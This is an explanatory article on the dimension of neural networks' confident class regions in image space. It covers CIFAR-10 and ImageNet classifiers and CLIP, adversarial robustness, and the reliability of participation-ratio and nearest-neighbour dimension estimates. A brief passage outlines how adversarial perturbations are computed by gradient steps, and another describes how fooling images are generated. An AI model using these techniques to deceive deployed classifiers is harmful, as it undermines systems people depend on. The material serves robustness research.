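# Perceptual manifolds of neural network classes and how their dimension compares with that of human concepts

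## Images as points, classifiers as regions, and what dimension means

A neural network's perceptual manifold for a class, say "cat", is the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class. It includes the cat photographs that the network gets right and every other arrangement of pixels that produces the same answer, most of which nobody has ever seen. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimated how many dimensions such sets have in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For ordinary image classifiers, their estimates range from thousands to over a hundred thousand, compared with about twenty for photographs of the same class. They think this gap explains why a tiny, well-chosen change to a picture can make a network misclassify it.

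### Pictures as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. ImageNet is a far larger collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly use its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

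Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, an image's 3,072 pixel values fix a point in a space with 3,072 axes, one for each value. This is the input space, and the number of its axes is the ambient dimension, D. Because every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, all possible images fill a cube, written [0,1]^D. The all-black image is at one corner and the all-white image is at the opposite one. Increasing one pixel's red value moves the point along one axis, and a cross-fade between two photographs traces a straight line between their points.

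Intuitions from ordinary space go wrong in this cube. The cube is almost empty of photographs. With 256 levels per value, there are 256^3072 different CIFAR-size images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and an image picked at random will practically always look like coloured static. Distances are also larger than one might guess. Two random points differ by a moderate amount on each axis, and these differences add up over thousands of axes. The expected squared distance is D/6, which is 512 for CIFAR-10, so the points lie roughly 22.6 units apart. This distance will be useful later for judging how small a "small" change is.

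### From a point to a label

A classifier takes the D numbers of an image, runs them through many layers of arithmetic whose constants training has adjusted, and ends with one score per class. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into class probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here x is the image, z_c is the score for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one. Suppose there are only three classes, and an image scores 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. Softmax gives cat 87%, dog 12% and truck a little under 2%. If the cat score rises to 5, cat's probability rises to about 95%.

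The probabilities from this formula depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. An ordinary classifier also has no output for "none of these", so even a patch of static gets ten probabilities, and one of them may well be 99%. A high probability for "cat" means that the cat score is far above the other nine, which doesn't guarantee that the image looks like a cat. Training uses photographs, so it constrains the network's outputs mainly at and near photographs. It does little to constrain them in the rest of the cube, which is nearly all of it.

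Assigning each point of the cube to its most probable class divides the cube into ten regions, with borders where two classes tie for first place. Near a border, the probability is split between classes. Elsewhere, one class may have a probability above 90%, and these confident zones cannot overlap because the probabilities sum to one. The confident part of the cat region is, roughly, the network's perceptual manifold for "cat". This construction does not determine whether the manifold is in one piece or many, or whether it is thick or thin.

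### What dimension counts

A wire hanging in a room is one-dimensional because one number, the distance from its end, is enough to locate any point on it. It stays one-dimensional when coiled, even though the coil extends along all three of the room's axes. A bedsheet needs two numbers, whether crumpled or flat, and a block of wood needs three. This count, called the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and remain in the object. It can never exceed the ambient dimension, which is the dimension of the surrounding space.

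Sets of images work the same way. If a fixed camera photographs a mug while only the lamp's brightness changes, nearly every pixel value changes, but the images lie along a curve in the 3,072-dimensional cube because a single variable controls them all. If the mug also turns, the images spread out over a surface. Photographs of cats vary with pose, coat, lighting, background and much else, but there is no reason to expect anything like 3,072 such variables, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together.

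By the plain definition, a sheet of paper is three-dimensional, like a brick, because a point inside it can move in three independent directions without leaving it. But an A4 sheet measures 210 by 297 millimetres and is only about a tenth of a millimetre thick, so someone writing on it can treat it as two-dimensional. An effective dimension is any measure that counts only the directions in which a set extends substantially. What counts as substantial depends on the scale we choose, so the same sheet has three effective dimensions at a microscopic scale and zero at the scale of a kilometre.

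A classifier's confident regions are like a sheet of paper, which is strictly three-dimensional but very thin in one direction. Class probabilities change continuously with pixel values, so if an image has a cat probability of 95%, a sufficiently small change to any of its 3,072 values will leave it above 90%. Every non-empty region of this kind therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, for every class and every network, and the strict count can't distinguish them. Any interesting claim that one "cat" set has fewer dimensions than another has to be about how many of its directions are long and how many are very short at some chosen scale.

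Dimension can serve as a measure of size because the number of small cells that fill a cube grows exponentially with the cube's dimension. A line of length one divides into 10 pieces a tenth as long, a unit square into 100 squares with sides of that length, a unit cube into 1,000 small cubes, and a d-dimensional unit cube into 10^d. A twenty-dimensional cube therefore has 10^20 cells, and a three-thousand-dimensional one has 10^3000. In this sense, a difference in dimension can mean exponentially more images.

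The comparison holds the side length fixed, but in high dimensions even a modest difference in side length changes the volume enormously. A cube that covers nine tenths of each of the 3,072 axes takes up only about one part in 10^141 of the input space. A set can therefore have nearly as many dimensions as the space around it and fill almost none of that space.

### Small changes that fool a network

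An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network misclassify it, although people see no difference. Researchers define "small" by setting a limit on the change. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value. Each of the image's 3,072 values may therefore move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3%, in either direction. Changing every value by the full 8 steps moves the image only about 1.7 units, compared with the 22.6 that separate two random points.

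An effective change is easy to find. The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the correct class's score, shifts every value slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the allowed size, and repeats.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when the attacker may do this. Nobody can check every point within the budget, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the network still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says it is still widely considered the most reliable benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended networks.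 For reference, it also lists an ordinary network, which has 94.78% accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack.

The defence that has worked best is adversarial training. At each step the training program attacks the network's current version, typically with ten small nudges per image, and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols, it looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average over training images x, with labels y, of

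max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where δ is the attacker's change, ε the budget and L the classification error. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, every competitive model on the leaderboard relies on this method. They add that the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying, because attacks tailored to such defences frequently break them.

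Robust accuracy improved substantially, but progress then slowed. An early adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04%. On 2 April 2026, the top network on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it using 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

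A modified version of the same network, MeanSparse, scores higher, at 75.28% on AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cuts this to 73.10%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report another higher figure, 74.97%, for a network of a different design. The April leaderboard does not include that network and has no entries from venues later than 2024, so its ranking may partly reflect who still submits. The state of the art seems to be around 74 or 75%.

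Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones. On average, the defended networks were 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

The part of the definition that says people see no difference needs a caveat. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the team judged that 727 no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. Some of these clearly showed something else. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network did, they would score about 90% on the full attacked set. Three team members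 are a very small panel, but the result is enough to show that 8/255 is a convention and does not mark the limit of what people can notice.

### A model that matches pictures to text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can be asked about concepts that are on no fixed list, unlike the classifiers above. One part of it turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training on a huge collection of captioned pictures pushes the two lists towards each other when the picture and caption belong together. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To use CLIP as a classifier, one scores an image against "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on, and takes the best match.

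Any string of text, even nonsense, therefore defines a region of input space containing the images that score highly against it. An image's score for one text doesn't depend on which other texts are being compared, whereas a softmax probability depends on the competing classes. Like other classifiers, CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Fort showed in 2021.

For either kind of model, we can ask how much of the whole cube of possible images, static included, the network calls "cat", and how that set compares with the set people would call "cat". The network can classify any point in the cube, although there are far too many points to try them all. The human set is much harder to measure because people can judge only a few thousand pictures before they get tired, so researchers usually have to use photographs from a dataset in its place.

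## How a class's perceptual manifold is defined

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

PM(c) = { x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > p0 }

The formula defines the manifold as every image in the cube that the network assigns to class c with probability above a threshold p0, which is 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. For a given network and class, raising the threshold can only remove images from this set.

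### A two-pixel example

Consider an image with just two grey pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier with two classes, "bright" and "dark". A logistic classifier multiplies the pixels by weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the resulting score into a probability:

p(bright | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

This probability exceeds 0.9 exactly when w·x + b > ln 9 (about 2.2). This inequality defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line in two dimensions, or of a hyperplane in more. The perceptual manifold for "bright" is the part of that half-space inside the square of possible images.

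Let both weights be 4 and let b be −4. The classifier rates "bright" as more likely when x1 + x2 is above 1, which covers half the square. It is confident only when x1 + x2 is above 1.55, which leaves a triangle in the white corner with about 10% of the square's area. At a threshold of 0.8, the triangle covers 21%. At 0.99, the set is empty, because even the all-white image has only a 98.2% probability of "bright" under the classifier. Whenever the set is not empty, it is two-dimensional.

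Doubling both weights and b leaves the border between the classes and every label unchanged, but the triangle at 0.9 grows from 10% of the square to 26%. Two networks can therefore give every image the same label and still have different perceptual manifolds, because one has larger scores than the other.

A deep network has bent decision boundaries and more than two classes. With ten classes, the probability of "cat" passes 0.9 when its score leads the next highest by 2.2, if the other eight are far lower, or by 4.4 if all nine other classes tie. On ImageNet, where the threshold is 0.8, the required lead is 1.4 over a single competing class and 8.3 over 999 tied ones.

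### Where the thresholds sit

Salvatore and colleagues justify the 0.9 threshold by comparing it with the confidence networks assign to photographs. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often assign test images a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks assign only 60 to 70% to the test images they classify correctly. On ImageNet, many ordinary networks assign 85% or more, and robust ones again assign 60 to 70%. A typical cat photograph is therefore inside an ordinary network's "cat" set but outside a robust network's, which makes the two sets harder to compare.

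CLIP has no class probabilities, so the definition for a text t uses the match score instead:

PM_CLIP(t) = { x ∈ [0,1]^D : cos(f(x), g(t)) ≥ c0 }

Here f(x) and g(t) are CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, and c0 is 0.6. Matching photographs score only about 0.3 against a vague text such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The score for white noise drops to about 0.17 when the text is a long, detailed description.

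Expressed as angles, these cosines put a typical photograph about 73 degrees from its text and noise about 76 degrees away, while a member of the set must be within 53 degrees. Salvatore and colleagues chose a strict threshold to keep the concept clear of the noise background. The threshold of 0.6 does so, but it also excludes ordinary photographs. The set for "a photo of a cat" therefore consists of images that match the words far better, by CLIP's measure, than photographs of cats do. Because texts don't compete for probability as classes do, the definition also allows one image to belong to the sets of two different texts.

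### An older meaning of the term

Neuroscientists were already using "perceptual manifold" in a different sense. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) start with a population of N neurons. The neurons' responses to one picture of a dog are N firing rates, which together give one point in an N-dimensional space. If the dog turns or comes closer, the point moves. An object's perceptual manifold is the set of all points the responses reach as the stimulus varies but the object stays the same. The definition also works with the units of an artificial network in place of neurons. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) review work that applies the same tools to networks for images, speech and language.

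The older definition collects the responses to a given object, while the 2026 definition collects all the inputs that produce a given response.

Dimension is also used differently in the older setting, where it helps predict how many objects a linear readout, a weighted sum of the neurons' activities with a cut-off, can sort into two arbitrary groups. Chung and colleagues note that the limit is about two objects per neuron if each object is a single point. If each object extends infinitely in k directions, the limit falls to 2/(1 + 2k) per neuron. With 1,000 neurons and k equal to 10, that is about 95 objects instead of 2,000. Real manifolds are finite in size and fall between these two cases, so the theory describes each one by an effective radius and an effective dimension, both calculated from the points that constrain the readout. The readout can sort more objects when either value is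 smaller.

These figures can't be compared directly with dimensions in input space. The axes here are neurons or units, so a layer with 512 units cannot produce a dimension above 512, whatever the size of the image. The points also come from pictures of the object, whereas an input-space set may contain static. A measured dimension of 20 for "dog" in a network's last layer is compatible with almost any dimension for the same network's "dog" set in input space.

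*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) called the input-space set a "class manifold" and also defined it by a probability threshold. Fort and Ganguli worked on both that paper and the 2026 one. The earlier definition, however, covers all of D-dimensional space, so the manifold can include points whose pixel values are negative or far brighter than white.

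### Why the strict dimension is always D

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like flat space when one zooms in far enough, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. Chung and Abbott remark that the structures neuroscientists call manifolds often don't meet this definition, because recordings are noisy and sample the stimuli sparsely. A classifier's confident set meets it in the interior of the cube, but only trivially.

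The reason is that a network's class probabilities change continuously with its input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reviews the standard result for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These networks divide input space into a finite number of flat-sided pieces. On each piece, every class score is a linear function of the pixels, and where two pieces meet, their functions give the same scores. The class scores are therefore continuous, and softmax is also continuous, so the class probabilities are too.

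Every image in the set therefore has a small ball of other members around it, cut off where the ball meets a wall of the cube. This makes the set open within the cube, so unless it is empty, it has all D dimensions, even for an untrained network.

CLIP's set includes images that score exactly 0.6, which may have no such ball around them. Every image that scores above 0.6 does have one, so the conclusion still holds. It would also hold for a person whose confidence varied smoothly with the picture. It does not hold for image files, because each value in a file has only 256 possible levels, which makes the files isolated points on a grid with a strict dimension of zero. The definition avoids this by allowing every value between 0 and 1.

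Strictly speaking, this set is a solid region, although "manifold" usually suggests a thin, curved sheet within a larger space. The region may be extremely thin in places. The undefended network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of zero under 8/255 attacks, which can move an image by at most about 1.7 units. The largest ball that fits inside the set around any test photograph the network confidently gets right must therefore have a radius smaller than that. In other directions the set may extend much further.

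Another strict definition is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole set, but it is no more useful. Fort and colleagues call it "very brittle" because an arbitrarily small shift of one point can change it, and they use an effective dimension instead.

The measured dimension therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure. A box in the CIFAR-10 cube with 20 sides of length 1 and 3,052 sides of length 0.01 has a strict dimension of 3,072, but its participation ratio, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread over the directions, is about 21. If the short sides grow to 0.1, the participation ratio rises to about 126. A method that tests whether one can move at all in each direction would return 3,072 for both boxes.

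A larger set does not always have a larger effective dimension. A round disc has a participation ratio of 2. Stretching it to ten times its width in one direction makes it larger but lowers the ratio to about 1.02. So lowering p0, which can only add images, could raise or lower the measured dimension.

### Earlier evidence of large confident regions

The idea that these regions contain far more than photographs predates both names for them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network classifies confidently but people cannot recognise. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in some class. One version changed individual pixels, while the other changed a small network that generated the whole image and tended to produce symmetry and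 repetition.

On handwritten digits, both versions soon found unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, 20,000 rounds of pixel changes produced a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes reached 99%. The pattern-generating version reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 rounds. Following the gradient of the class probability, starting from an average image with a little noise, also produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence. The low median for pixel changes therefore seems to reflect the search method at least as much as a shortage of such images.

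Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier that learns only to separate classes may assign a class a much larger region than its training examples occupy. Separate runs also produced quite different images for the same class, which is consistent with a region that extends in many directions. But they did not measure the region's extent, and finding individual members of a set is weak evidence about its dimension.

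They also tried to shrink the regions by retraining with an extra class for fooling images. For digits, evolution still found new fooling images at 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images from the same kind of pattern generator into the new class, so it had probably learned to recognise the generator's style.

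Hein and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks some confident regions are infinitely large if pixel values have no limits. Multiplying every pixel value by a growing factor moves an image outwards along a straight line. The network divides the space of images into finitely many flat-sided pieces, so the line eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical rates, which is unlikely in a trained network, in almost every direction one class's lead over the others grows without limit and its probability approaches 100%.

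The theorem applies to the unbounded version of the set that Fort and colleagues later used. The line soon leaves the cube, and Hein and colleagues note that the result does not directly cover images, so they tested that case by experiment. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they typically had to make random noise about eight times brighter before the network was 99.9% confident. When they clipped the values back into the cube, which turned most of them fully white, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

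They also tried milder noise, made by blurring random pixels and shuffled photographs. The ordinary network's average confidence in its predicted class was 82.5% on this noise and 94.9% on real test images. When an attacker could change each value of the noise by up to 0.3, the average rose to 100%.

Much of this came from the training. Hein and colleagues trained a second network on equal numbers of photographs and noise images, penalising it for the most confident answer an attacker could find within 0.3 of each noise image. Its average confidence was 10.0% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and 11.2% on attacked noise. Its error on real test images was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the ordinary network. A classifier can evidently exclude large amounts of static from its confident sets without losing accuracy on photographs. The attacks only covered images near one kind of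 noise, though, and in the brightening test the network still gave 3.4% of the clipped images more than 95% confidence. For a network trained the same way on photographs of house numbers, the share was 50.2%.

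## Drawing samples from the set and estimating dimension from them

Estimating the dimension of a network's "cat" set requires many images from inside it. If the set fills only a minute share of the cube, random images will almost never land in it, so Salvatore and colleagues take a random image and alter it until the network confidently calls it "cat". They collect up to a million such images per class and estimate the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio (PR) measures how evenly the images spread out over different directions, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) uses only the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours.

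### Climbing from noise into a class

The search method is projected gradient ascent. It resembles an adversarial attack, except that it starts from static instead of a photograph and sets no limit on how far the image may move. It works as follows:

1. Draw every pixel value at random, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the network's probability for the target class, and stop if it exceeds the threshold p0.
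3. Otherwise, compute the gradient of ln p(c | x), which gives the rate at which the log-probability would rise with each pixel value.
4. Multiply the gradient by a fixed step size and add it to the image.
5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, then go back to step 2.

The fifth step is the projection, which keeps the image inside the cube. The search also gives up after a maximum number of rounds.

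For a softmax classifier, the gradient in the third step is

∇ ln p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

so each step raises the target's score relative to an average of all the scores, weighted towards the classes the network currently favours. The logarithm helps because a class with a probability of one in a million has a nearly flat probability around the starting image, whereas its log-probability can still have a clear slope.

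The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with both weights at 4 and b at −4, gives an image with pixels at 0.3 and 0.6 a 40% probability of "bright". With a step size of 0.05, the search raises both pixels by 0.12 in the first step and by less in each later one. After six steps, the pixels are at about 0.63 and 0.93, the probability is 90.2%, and the search stops.

The second pixel was 0.3 brighter than the first at the start, and it still is at the end, because the search moved the image only along the direction that raises the probability and left the rest unchanged. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction during the search, but a short search still leaves most of the original static in place.

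### Where the samples land

In the two-pixel example, about 90% of random starting points lie outside the "bright" triangle, and the search moves them to a thin strip just inside its long edge. The other 10% start inside and stay where they are. Because most samples end up near that edge, they are not uniform draws from the set.

Sampling near the edge of the set matters less in high dimensions than a two- or three-dimensional picture suggests. Almost all of a 3,072-dimensional ball's volume lies within the outermost 1% of its radius, so uniform draws from it would also land near its surface. A more serious concern is that the search may over-sample some parts of the edge, because it reaches each part in proportion to how many noise images lead there, which need not match the volume nearby. If a "cat" set contains both a huge region of static and a small region of recognisable cats, a search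 that starts from static will probably never reach the smaller region.

Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to use a different optimiser in the search, particularly for CLIP. They switched to Adam, which scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient. For other networks, mostly the more robust ones, they sometimes added random noise to the steps or used momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. The samples for different networks therefore come from slightly different procedures. The extra noise could affect the comparison because it adds variation unrelated to the class.

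The study covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks with ten classes each. The search failed for two of the 180 network-class pairs, "dog" in one robust network and "horse" in the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that leads RobustBench. These two sets may be empty, since robust networks rarely reach 90% confidence even on photographs, but a failed search does not prove it. In another highly robust network, dog and horse were among the three classes with the lowest PR, so leaving out the failed class may make the average for each of these two networks slightly too high.

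They also left out networks that use gradient masking, which hinders gradient-based attacks by making gradients uninformative. Sampling from these networks would have taken much more computation. The results therefore cover only networks where following the gradient reaches the set fairly easily.

### The participation ratio

The first step in calculating the PR is to find the collection's average image and the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together around that average. The matrix's eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud of images, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. Then

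PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Suppose three directions have eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1. Their sum is 6 and their squares add to 18, so the PR is 36/18 = 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 would give about 1.2. The PR ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to D, when the variance is the same in every direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, note that when the PR is n, the n directions with the most variance typically account for 70 to 80% of the total.

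The PR treats the cloud as if it were flat. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but points spread evenly around it have a PR of 2. A million separate points scattered through the cube have an intrinsic dimension of zero and a PR close to D. A high PR therefore means that a set extends in many directions, but not that one can move in those directions without leaving it.

The PR also depends on the size of the sample. Two images differ along only one line, so their PR is 1 even if they come from a set that fills the cube. With more images the estimate rises, but chance still makes some directions look more variable than others, and this unevenness lowers the PR. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for recordings of brain activity, where researchers see only some of the neurons and only some of the possible stimuli:

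1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

Here P is the number of stimuli and Q the number of neurons. P, Q and the true dimension combine like resistors in parallel, so the smallest has the most influence. With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true dimension of 50, the rule gives about 29. It assumes that all three quantities are large and that the centred responses have similar lengths.

In pixel space every pixel is known, so the middle term, which accounts for unseen neurons, drops out and leaves 1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/N + 1/PR(true) for N images. With 5,000 images, a true value of 10, typical of photographs of a class, gives a measured value of 9.98. With 100,000 images, a true value of 150,528 gives only about 60,000. A limited sample therefore hardly affects the figures for photographs, but it can greatly lower those for networks.

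*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on the internal representations of language models, explains that noise of equal strength in all directions, by contrast, raises the PR towards the full dimension of the space. This effect is strong in images that still contain most of their initial noise.

### Two nearest neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced 2NN, which estimates the number of directions in which a set extends locally. For each point, it uses the distances r1 and r2 to the nearest and second-nearest other points.

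Suppose we know r2. The nearest neighbour is then somewhere inside a ball of radius r2 around the point. If the points are evenly scattered in d dimensions, the chance that it lies within a smaller radius is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, and a ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power d. So the chance that the ratio μ = r2/r1 exceeds a given value is that value to the power −d, which gives the cumulative distribution

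F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The density of the points doesn't affect the ratio, because it scales both distances equally. Setting F to one half gives a median ratio of 2^(1/d). This is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.00023 in three thousand, so in high dimensions the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first.

The formula can be rewritten as −ln(1 − F) = d ln μ, which is a straight line through the origin with slope d. To estimate d, the method sorts the measured ratios, uses each one's rank divided by N as its value of F, and fits this line to the results.

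A few very large ratios can distort the fit. When Facco and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 points from a twenty-dimensional distribution with many distant outliers, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth, which they dropped from then on. Salvatore and colleagues keep every ratio except the largest, for which the logarithm is undefined. This probably makes little difference for their noise-like samples, but in a set of photographs, a pair of near-duplicates could produce a very large ratio.

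### Why 2NN falls short in high dimensions

The derivation assumes that points are evenly spread around each point, out to its second-nearest neighbour. This fails in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbours are far away. Among a million random CIFAR-size images, the nearest to any given image is about 21.5 units away, while the typical distance is 22.6. The cube's sides are only one unit long, so a ball of that radius extends far outside the cube, and only the part inside contains any images. As the radius grows, the number of images in the ball therefore rises much more slowly than it would if they filled the whole ball evenly, and the estimate is too low.

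Correcting this underestimate would take impossibly many samples. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many points, which is a factor of about a million for d = 20 and 10^903 for d = 3,000. Salvatore and colleagues therefore present their 2NN values for networks as lower bounds.

Tests on shapes of known dimension show that 2NN gives underestimates even at dimension ten. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports 2NN estimates of 9.1 for a cube of dimension 10, 14.2 for dimension 17, 18.8 for dimension 24 and 40.2 for dimension 70. These figures contradict Facco and colleagues, who had tested the method only up to dimension 20 and described its error on ordinary cubes as an overestimate. Some other estimators in the same comparison were almost exactly right on the 70-dimensional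 cube, but the dimension of a uniformly filled cube is easy to estimate.

Noise can instead make 2NN's estimates too high. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a test of 2NN on spheres of one to eight dimensions, using 500 points with a little noise in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high, including an estimate of 18.7 for the one-dimensional sphere. The team drew no conclusions from its own dimension measurements. Chun and colleagues also found that 2NN overestimated the dimension of noisy simulated data. So 2NN gives a lower bound only if every direction in which the points vary should count, however little they vary along it.

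The spacing of the points affects whether the estimate counts directions in which the set extends only a short way. Facco and colleagues demonstrated this with 50,000 points on a flat plane, blurred slightly in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. Larger samples had closer neighbours, so the blur began to raise the estimate. They advise trying many sample sizes to find a plateau, a range over which the estimate stays constant, and taking the estimate there as the relevant dimension.

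Other recent work gives reason for caution about dimension estimates. *HomID* (2025) is a benchmark of artificial shapes that extend further in some directions than in others. It describes this unevenness as an underexplored cause of failure in dimension estimation. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, concluded that research on dimension estimation "lacks systematic evaluation".

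Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built image sets whose dimension they controlled and used them to measure curvature, volume and how close a surface comes to folding back on itself. One set contains three simple shapes, each at 16 sizes, 16 angles and 16 positions along each of two axes, for a total of 196,608 images. They did not test PR or 2NN, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods. But they describe general-purpose estimators of such properties as unreliable or difficult to deploy in this setting, and their own method, which needs a dense, regular grid of images, works only up to four or five dimensions. A grid with 16 settings for each of twenty variables would need about 10^24 images. A million images spread over a grid with 3,072 axes would give only 1.0045 settings per axis.

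### How the estimates change with sample size

Salvatore and colleagues checked their estimates by recalculating them on subsets of different sizes, up to the full million samples. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the PR levels off before a million, but the 2NN estimate keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. By the plateau test that Facco and colleagues recommend, one cannot determine the dimension of these sets at the available sample sizes. The order of the networks stays the same throughout, with robust networks below ordinary ones, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the individual values.

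For CLIP at its full resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, neither estimate settles by a million images. On ImageNet, the team calculated only the PR because of the computation required. The PR levels off for the robust networks but is still rising for the ordinary network. Both estimates settle for the LSUN photographs that the team compared with CLIP.

### The same estimates for pure noise

As a check on these methods, we can calculate the PR they would return if the search did nothing. The samples would be random noise, with a variance of 1/12 in every direction and a true PR of D. The rule from Chun and colleagues then gives an expected PR of D/(1 + D/N). With a million images, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for 224 by 224 images. Neither team reports this calculation.

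The 2NN estimate for noise can be worked out only roughly. The squared distances from one noise image to all the others average 512 on CIFAR-10 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10. The smallest of a million such values should be between four and five standard deviations below the average, at about 464. At that distance, increasing the radius by 0.1% includes about 60% more images, whereas the formula behind 2NN gives 22 times as many in 3,072 dimensions. Under that formula, a 60% increase corresponds to a dimension of about 470, so the estimate should be between 450 and 500, allowing for the approximations. The same reasoning gives about 3,500 for 224 by 224 images.

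| Network | Axes | PR from Salvatore and colleagues | PR of a million noise images | 2NN from the same paper | 2NN of a million noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | 3,063 | at least 500 | 450 to 500 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 3,063 | at least 412 | 450 to 500 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 130,800 | none | about 3,500 |
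| CLIP, 224 by 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 130,800 | at least 3,450 | about 3,500 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the estimates and their growth with sample size are about what one would get without any network. By the same reasoning, the 2NN estimate for CIFAR-size noise would be about 380 with 10,000 images and rise by somewhat less than 50 with each tenfold increase in images. It should also grow with the square root of the number of axes. CLIP's full input has 49 times as many axes as a CIFAR-10 image, and its 2NN estimate is, as expected, about seven times that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

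Other measurements in the paper are consistent with this. The eigenvalues for ordinary networks cluster tightly around 0.1, and those of a million noise images would fall between about 0.074 and 0.093. Salvatore and colleagues describe these networks' samples as "effectively white noise" because coarse and fine patterns are equally strong in them. CLIP's values were practically the same for meaningful texts and a string of gibberish. The researchers interpret this as evidence that CLIP's sets are enormous whatever the text, but the values would also be this similar if the estimates mainly reflected the starting images.

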